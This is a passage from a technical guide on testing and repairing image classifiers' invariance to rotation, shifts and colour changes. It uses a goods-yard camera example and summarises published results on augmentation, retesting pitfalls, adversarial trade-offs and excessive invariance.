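Sensei was also compared with two other methods. The first repairs a finished network by collecting the versions it failed on and training for five more passes. On CIFAR-10 this reached 43.7%, compared with Sensei's 70.7%. The comparison isn't quite even, because five passes are few, but the method is also limited because the collected failures stay fixed while the network changes, whereas Sensei keeps looking for new ones. The second method, mixup, trains on blends of two pictures. It raised the CIFAR-10 networks' ordinary accuracy from 88.0% to 92.5%, but their worst-case accuracy only from 1.4% to 1.7%.

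### Voting, built-in symmetry and straightening

Voting needs no new training, but ten copies take about ten times as long to process. It can also lower accuracy. On MNIST, it cut the standard network's accuracy over the full grid from 26.0% to 18.8%, and on CIFAR-10 it cut accuracy on the original pictures from 92.6% to 80.4%. The copies are turned by up to 15°, so a digit already at 30° may reach the network at 45°. Networks trained on rotated pictures are much less affected by this, and voting raised the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 71.2% to 81.5%.

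The rule for combining the outputs from transformed copies also affects accuracy. In *Geometric Data Augmentation Based on Feature Map Ensemble* (2021), a standard network correctly labelled 55.2% of one set of transformed CIFAR-10 pictures. Averaging its outputs over transformed copies raised this to 71.5%, and taking the maximum raised it to 83.3%.

A designer can also build the averaging into the network. van der Ouderaa and van der Wilk (2022), in *Learning Invariant Weights in Neural Networks*, start from a network g that is not invariant and average it over a range of transformations:

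f(x) = ∫ g(T(x)) p(T) dT,

where p(T) states how much weight each transformation T gets. The first layer multiplies the picture by a grid of weights W, and W(Tx) = (WT)x, so the network can transform its weights instead of the picture. Spreading p over the full circle would make a 6 and a 9 indistinguishable, so the network learns during training how wide the range should be.

In their simplest comparison, van der Ouderaa and van der Wilk tested fixed ranges of rotation. Widening the range from 5° to 45° raised accuracy on fully rotated digits from 79.3% to 87.4%, while accuracy on upright digits barely changed (96.0% to 95.9%). These networks had a single hidden layer, so the result illustrates the method more than it guides work on current models. The amount of computation also grows quickly. Three sample points for each of six kinds of change make 3⁶ = 729 copies, so they usually draw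 the samples at random.

Filtering against aliasing had some of the best results among repairs from 2025. Michaeli and Soudry's redesigned transformer, described earlier, lost less than one point of accuracy on their half-pixel grid, but it took much longer to train and helps with shifts, not rotation. In 2026, Qiu and colleagues trained one vision-language model on upright sketches, which greatly improved its detection of rotation but not necessarily its naming of rotated objects.

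The last kind of repair turns the picture to a standard pose before the model processes it. Gandikota and colleagues' straightening step beat training on the hardest rotations, but no longer did so when the interpolation method changed. Singhal and colleagues' 2025 method needs no retraining but has to generate and score several versions of every picture.

All of this may be unnecessary for the yard. The camera's tilt is constant, so an installer can level the bracket, or measure the tilt once and have the software rotate every frame to correct for it.

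### How a retest goes wrong

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, recommend validating a retrained network on a set of pictures separate from those used to repair it. They explain that the network may have memorised the failing cases, so passing them is "not very meaningful" and probably misleading. In ordinary software, by contrast, passing a test that previously failed is good evidence that the repair worked.

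A separate set also becomes less reliable if a developer tests on it repeatedly. A model just below the pass mark has up to a 5% chance of passing one test. If ten repairs each leave the model just below the mark, and each is tested on fresh pictures, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the developer reuses one set and picks repairs by their scores on it, the model may also become fitted to those pictures. It is safest to use one set while developing the repair and keep another for the final test.

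A network trained on rotated images can also learn how the software renders them, such as how it fills the empty corners. Engstrom and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with either black or mirrored corners, then tested each network on both kinds over the full grid.

| Corners in training | Tested with black corners | Tested with mirrored corners |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.9% | 40.6% |
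| Mirrored | 41.5% | 54.0% |
| Either, at random | 57.0% | 52.6% |

Retesting the first network only with black corners would overestimate the repair by up to 19 points for other kinds of corner. Training on both kinds has little downside.

The opposite mistake is to update the image library between the two tests. Suppose the old model scores 90% with the old library and the repaired one scores 94% with the new library. If the old model also scores 93% with the new library, the repair accounts for only one of the four points. The tester should therefore run both models with both libraries. ISO's draft recommends a similar check when a network is deployed on different hardware or software, since a change in numerical precision can alter its outputs.

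A repair can lower accuracy on the untouched pictures, so they need testing too. The clearest example is the ten-point drop on ImageNet after plain augmentation. Sensei improved ordinary accuracy on four of its five datasets, but on the clothes pictures accuracy fell from 92.8% to 89.5%. Even a repair that helps overall can introduce new errors. In *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020), adding rotated digits to the training data corrected the network's answers on 57 of 10,000 test pictures and spoiled them on 18. By the paired formula given earlier, the gain is 0.39 ± 0.17 percentage points. Some of the 18 errors may be due to chance in training, because the repaired network still got those pictures right in an average of 30% of nine training runs. Somebody should still check any new error that could be dangerous, such as a misread stop sign.

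A retest should repeat every invariance test in the original requirement, plus the most common combinations, because a repair can improve accuracy under one transformation and reduce it under another. Engstrom and colleagues' plain augmentation included both rotations and shifts. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under every tested rotation from 45.0% to 47.3%, but accuracy under every tested shift fell from 60.4% to 45.7%. A retest on rotation alone would have missed that fall. After worst-of-ten training, both figures were about 61%.

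Even an unchanged model needs retesting, because its surroundings change. ISO's draft requires regular tests on newly collected data against the original thresholds, with more frequent tests where the risk is higher. If the model keeps learning while in use, the draft requires tests on both the old and new data.

### What the test report must contain

ISO's draft asks organisations to document the intended use, the expected behaviour, the thresholds, the choice of data and any tool that generated or altered it. For someone else to repeat an invariance test, that has to become quite specific:

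- **The model:** the exact version, its numerical precision, the hardware, and any resizing or cropping before the picture reaches it. For a model that answers in text, also the prompts, the temperature and the rule for matching answers.
- **The pictures:** where they came from, how the tester chose them, how many there are in each class, and how many show the same object. The report should also state which pictures the developer used for training or repair.
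- **The transformation:** its formula, direction, range and step, and the order if there are several.
- **The rendering:** the library and its version, the interpolation method, the treatment of corners, and the file format and quality.
- **The requirement:** the score, the threshold, the confidence, the reason for each, and the date on which someone fixed them.
- **The results:** accuracy on the untouched pictures, at each angle and for each class, with margins of error, and the number of pictures that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
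- **The history:** each repair, its settings and random seeds, and how many times the developer has already used this test set.
- **The raw answers:** one line for each picture at each angle. For the yard this is a file of 42,000 short lines, and with it a reader can calculate any score that the tester left out.

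## What invariance results say about a model's robustness as a whole

A complete test report for the goods-yard camera supports a claim only about how often the classifier labels vehicles correctly when the camera tilts by up to 10°. Readers usually want to infer from this whether the classifier will also work at a new site, in fog, or against somebody who is trying to fool it. Most of the studies below date from 2018 to 2024 and tested networks that are now old, but they show which of these inferences are risky and why.

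### Accuracy on new pictures

In 2022, Deng and colleagues compared the invariance and accuracy of 150 ImageNet classifiers, from old convolutional networks to large transformers. They measured invariance to quarter and half turns and to the removal of colour, using Effective Invariance, the score that rewards confident agreement. The eight test sets were the standard ImageNet set, three newly collected versions of it, sketches, artistic renderings, heavily blurred pictures, and 7,500 photographs that an older network had misclassified.

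More invariant models were nearly always more accurate. The correlation between rotation invariance and accuracy was above 0.915 in the main comparison and above 0.88 on the two hardest sets, where 83 of the models labelled under 20% of the pictures correctly. The correlation between invariance to colour removal and accuracy was above 0.84, and was highest on the artistic renderings, where colour is a poor guide to what a picture shows.

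These correlations measure accuracy on the scale ln(a/(1 - a)), where going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. A correlation of 0.915 leaves about 16% of the variation on that scale unexplained. The 150 models also vary widely in quality, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. Between two good models with similar scores, the more invariant one could easily be less accurate.

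The finding doesn't show that making a model more invariant would make it more accurate, because something else may raise both. Training data is a likely cause, since the models trained on the largest collections tended to score high on both. The correlation also depended on how invariance was measured. When Deng and colleagues used the distance between the two sets of class scores, the correlation was strong (0.86) on the standard test set but 0.30 or weaker on three harder ones.

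Changing the invariance of one network gives better evidence about cause and effect. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 pictures with and without random rotations of up to 180°. Training with rotations raised accuracy on randomly rotated test pictures from 34.0% to 83.8%, but lowered it on upright ones from 92.9% to 85.0%. Michaeli and Soudry's exactly shift-invariant transformer from 2025 was also slightly less accurate on unshifted pictures than the ordinary version.

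Training on shifted pictures can also improve accuracy on ordinary ones. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) trained a ResNet-18 network on ImageNet pictures shifted at random by up to 30%. Its accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 69.1%, compared with 63.5% when trained without shifts. Objects in ImageNet photographs appear in many positions but seldom upside down, so learning to tolerate shifts probably helps with ordinary pictures in a way that learning to tolerate half turns doesn't.

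Whether a network follows the general trend also depends on how its invariance was raised. Fourteen ResNet-50 networks trained with heavy data augmentation followed the trend on the standard test set but not on the photographs chosen for their difficulty. Three trained on more real pictures followed it on both. Deng and colleagues also warn that networks with rotation invariance built in may not follow the trend at all.

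The correlation is still useful to someone who has no labels. When Deng and colleagues ran a single network on many artificially degraded versions of ImageNet, its accuracy and invariance fell together, with correlations above 0.93. An operator who moves a camera to a new site can therefore measure the model's invariance to rotation on the first thousand unlabelled pictures and compare it with the score from the old site. A large fall is a good reason to pay for labels. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that accuracy has held, because a model can give the same wrong answer before and after a picture is rotated.

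Invariance results may be only modestly better than the model's ordinary confidence at predicting failures on individual pictures, as they were in the 2026 experiment by Wei and colleagues described earlier.

### From one transformation to another

A model that has learned to handle rotation may or may not handle changes in brightness. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, tested seven standard convolutional networks and one trained to judge whether two pictures show the same object. They trained a separate copy of each network on each of six changes: rotation, size, position, brightness, contrast and viewpoint. They trained the networks on pictures of computer-drawn objects from ten classes, such as benches and clocks, and tested them on ten other classes, such as guitars and sofas.

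In each trial, the researchers compared a network's features for one object with its features for five candidates, all randomly transformed. The network was right if the most similar candidate was the same object, so guessing would score 20%. When the test used the same transformation as training, accuracy was around 90%, except for viewpoint, where it was around 70%. Five training objects per class were enough to reach these accuracies.

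Invariance carried over well to new objects but mostly not to other transformations. A network trained on shifted pictures did no better on rotation than one trained on untransformed pictures. The only exceptions were brightness and contrast, where invariance to one carried over to the other. That makes sense because both rescale pixel values and leave every edge in place.

Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, ran a broader version of this experiment with 18 kinds of change. They pasted photographs of objects onto nature scenes, applied one kind of change to the object, and trained a separate network for each kind. Their score is the distance between a network's features for two versions of a picture, divided by the average distance between its features for any two pictures, so a lower score means the network is more invariant.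 The table gives averages for ResNet-18 networks.

| Test pictures | Trained on the tested change | Trained on another change | Trained on no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same objects as in training | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The last two columns are nearly equal in the first three rows, so training on one change gave almost no average benefit for the others. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly worse than training on none, but the scores vary too much between runs to draw a firm conclusion from that difference.

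The averages do not show that, in a few cases, training on one transformation improved invariance to another. Training on rotation or on shear, which slants the picture, also made networks more invariant to flips, but training on flips did not help with rotation or shear. Training on hue changes helped with colour removal, and vice versa.

In a further experiment, Speicher and colleagues reused trained networks for a new task, retraining only the last layer, and found that gaps in a network's invariance lowered accuracy. Networks that had originally trained on every transformation in the new task, with or without extra ones, reached almost 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of missing transformations grew.

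A good brightness result for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs is poor evidence that it is also invariant to rotation, because training can increase one invariance while reducing the other. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks and found that training on ImageNet increased invariance to shifts and to changes in appearance such as brightness, but reduced invariance to rotation and shear.

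This is compatible with the correlation across 150 models, which compares weak models with strong ones. If rotation invariance correlates with accuracy at 0.915 and colour invariance correlates with accuracy at 0.84, the two must correlate with each other at about 0.55 or more. Someone choosing among unfamiliar models can therefore reasonably guess that the one with the best rotation result will be above average on colour too. But after repairing one model's handling of rotation, they shouldn't expect its handling of colour to improve, and have to test it.

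### Deliberate attacks

As expected, invariance to a transformation seems to help a model resist attacks that use that transformation. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) found that networks with built-in rotation equivariance were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Training against pixel attacks doesn't reliably help with rotation, as described earlier, and Kamath and colleagues found that training on rotation can make pixel attacks easier. They trained VGG16 networks on wider and wider ranges of rotation. As the range grew, the networks kept more of their labels under rotation but fewer under a gradient attack. For the network trained on the full circle, they report that robustness fell by more than 50% at an attack limit of just 2/255. The average distance from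 a picture to the nearest change of label also shrank, which would explain why smaller changes were enough to fool the network.

The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results for several ways of training, with attacks limited to 8/255.

| Training | Upright pictures | Random rotation, up to 180° | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Rotation | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0% |
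| Attacks | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Attacks, then rotation | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Rotation, then attacks | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Both at once | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotation, then both, made gradually harder | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

At this limit the ordinary network already fails on almost every picture, so the harm done by rotation training shows only at smaller limits. The fourth and fifth rows show that whichever kind of robustness the network learned second wiped out the first. Training on both at once kept some of each, but lowered accuracy on upright pictures by 38 points. Kamath and colleagues propose the remedy in the last row, which increases both the range of rotation and the strength of the attack as training proceeds. It beat training on both at once in all three columns, but fell well short of the specialised networks.

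Robustness to small changes in pixel values can conflict with robustness to shifts. Suppose one pixel in a fixed position indicates the class strongly, while a thousand others indicate it weakly, each averaging 0.1 above or below zero depending on the class. A classifier that relies on the strong pixel will withstand small changes to every value, but not a shift that moves this pixel elsewhere. A classifier that adds up the thousand weak pixels doesn't depend on their positions, but an attacker can reverse their averages by changing each value by 0.2. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that the trade-off is unavoidable in a two-class problem of this kind.

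Kamath and colleagues prove a numerical limit for a related problem, in which the strong feature stays in place but is right only with probability p. If a classifier's accuracy under attack is at least 1 - η, its accuracy on rotated inputs is at most

ηp / (1 - p).

With p = 0.9 and 92% accuracy under attack, the limit is 0.08 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 72%.

Real photographs contain many more kinds of clue, so these proofs show that a conflict is possible but not how severe it must be. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that even its best method for combining the two kinds of training did worse than specialised models in all but one setting. *TaFD* (2026) argues that a similar trade-off exists for colour changes.

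The rotation experiments used nearest-neighbour interpolation and black corners, which may account for some of their effects. The harm to robustness also grew with the range of rotation, so a repair covering only 10° would probably harm it less than one covering the full circle. If attackers are a concern, the developer should run the attack test before and after any such repair.

### Models that are too invariant

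A model can also be too invariant and ignore changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with a network that they could run backwards. The network turns a picture into a long list of numbers without losing any information. It then chooses the label from the first 1,000 numbers, one for each ImageNet class, and ignores the rest.

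The researchers combined the first 1,000 of the network's output numbers for one picture with the rest of its output numbers for another, then ran the network backwards to get a new picture. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. This worked with almost any pair of pictures. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in ResNet-152, which can't be run backwards.

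Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which does little to make a network learn other clues once one clue predicts the label. To test this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position gave away the class. A ResNet trained on these pictures made no errors on them, but it misread 73.8% of test digits without the extra pixel. When they used a background texture to give away the class instead, then shuffled the textures among the digits, the error rate was 87.8%.

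Another experiment used a loss that penalises the network whenever a second classifier can predict the label from the numbers the first one ignores. This pushes information about the class into the numbers the first classifier uses. For the reversible network, the new loss cut the error without the extra pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%, a clear improvement but still a poor result for reading digits.

Training against pixel attacks can cause excessive invariance more directly. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that pixel distance is a bad measure of meaning. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by the same ℓ2 distance as imperceptible noise. A model whose output stays the same under every change of that size must therefore label the pineapple "goldfinch".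 Training against only smaller changes avoids this, but the model may then fail on larger changes that don't alter what the picture shows.

To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues tried to turn MNIST digits into different digits. For each original, their program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 37% of the digits and the hand edits on 88% when each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

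On digits whose label the program had changed at that limit, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time. Every network designed to resist pixel changes agreed less often, between 8% and 27% of the time.

One of the tested models had a certificate, a proof that it would label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label for 96% of the 100 digits altered by the program, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit alters the true label, and many of these changes did. Certificates for rotation depend on the same assumption, and would be just as misleading for a 6 rotated far enough to look like a 9.

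Networks trained on pixel attacks plus small random rotations and shifts agreed with people more often than networks trained on pixel attacks alone, but less often than the ordinary network did.

Excessive invariance is easy to produce on MNIST because a few strokes can turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks resisted large pixel changes. For other models, excessive invariance matters most when somebody reuses a network for a new task. Speicher and colleagues pasted one of ten small objects at random onto each CIFAR-10 photograph and trained a network to label the photographs and ignore the objects. When they retrained its last layer to name the objects, it got only 15% right, barely better than guessing, because it had learned to discard the information the new task needed. A network originally trained without the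 objects reached 56%.

### A test in which the answer should change

An ordinary invariance test can't detect any of this, since a model that ignores too much passes it easily. It needs a companion test that applies changes that should alter the answer. Earlier examples are the repainted traffic light and the "must-change" edits for language models. For the goods yard, the test might work like this:

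1. Take 200 photographs of vans at the gate. For each, make one copy that keeps the answer, by tilting it 10°, and one that changes it, by replacing the van with a lorry of similar size and colour in the same place.
2. Ask several people who haven't seen the originals to label the changed copies, and keep only those on which at least 70% agree on "lorry".
3. As a control, cut out each van and paste it back, to check that the editing alone doesn't change the model's label.
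4. Among photographs that the model originally labelled correctly, count how often it gives the new label, how often it keeps the old one, and how often it gives some third label.

Suppose the model keeps its label on 98% of the tilted copies, but labels 60% of the lorries "lorry", 35% "van" and 5% "car". The "van" labels are the sign of excessive invariance. The model may be relying on something that didn't change, such as the lane that vans usually take. The "car" labels are ordinary errors. A program that always answers "van" would score 100% on the tilted copies and zero on the lorries.

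The changes should also vary in size. Replacing a van with a lorry that fills the frame alters so many pixels that even a poor model may change its output. A small change, such as adding a hazard sign to the back of the van, is a harder test if the label depends on the sign.

A tester with access to the model's features can run a rougher check without editing any pictures. Biscione and Bowers compare the average similarity I between two versions of the same object with the average similarity U between different objects:

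adjusted invariance = (I - U) / (1 - U).

If I is 0.95 and U is 0.90, the result is 0.5, because the model barely distinguishes the objects. If I stays at 0.95 and U is 0.40, the result is 0.92. A low result identifies a model that ignores nearly everything, but a model that tells objects apart by their backgrounds can still score high.

### The other parts of a robustness assessment

Invariance tests usually sit beside several other kinds of test, and each has its own blind spot.

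| Test | What it examines | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | One chosen change over a stated range | Every other change, and answers that stay the same when they shouldn't |
| Corruptions, such as noise and blur | Poor picture quality, often at a few fixed strengths | Strengths in between, and objects in new poses or places |
| Natural shifts | Real pictures from other sources, in which many things differ at once | Which difference caused any failure, and conditions that nobody photographed |
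| Attacks | The most harmful change found within a limit | Changes outside the limit, stronger attacks, and how often failures occur in normal use |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Whether the model holds back when a picture fits none of its classes | Accuracy on the classes it does know |

Natural shifts come closest to actual use, but no collection covers them all. Deng and colleagues note that none of their eight test sets tested for differences between geographical locations. Such collections also complement invariance tests. If accuracy drops at a new site, a tester can vary tilt, brightness and size separately on pictures from the old site to see which change reproduces the drop.

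Invariance tests are least informative about how a model handles unfamiliar inputs. A classifier whose only classes are cat, dog and fox has to give a badger one of those three labels. It may label the badger "fox" with high confidence at every angle, and so score perfectly on both consistency and Effective Invariance. Testing for this problem means showing the model things outside its classes and counting how often its confidence stays above the level at which the system acts without human review.

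The job determines which of these tests matter. The yard's camera works at night and in winter, so photographs from a whole year are probably worth more than any further test of rotation. Because rain and dirt get on the lens, the model also needs a corruption test. A tractor will eventually arrive, and the clerk needs to know whether the model will classify it as a lorry. Testing for pixel attacks can wait unless the label decides what a driver pays, since that would give someone a reason to attempt one.
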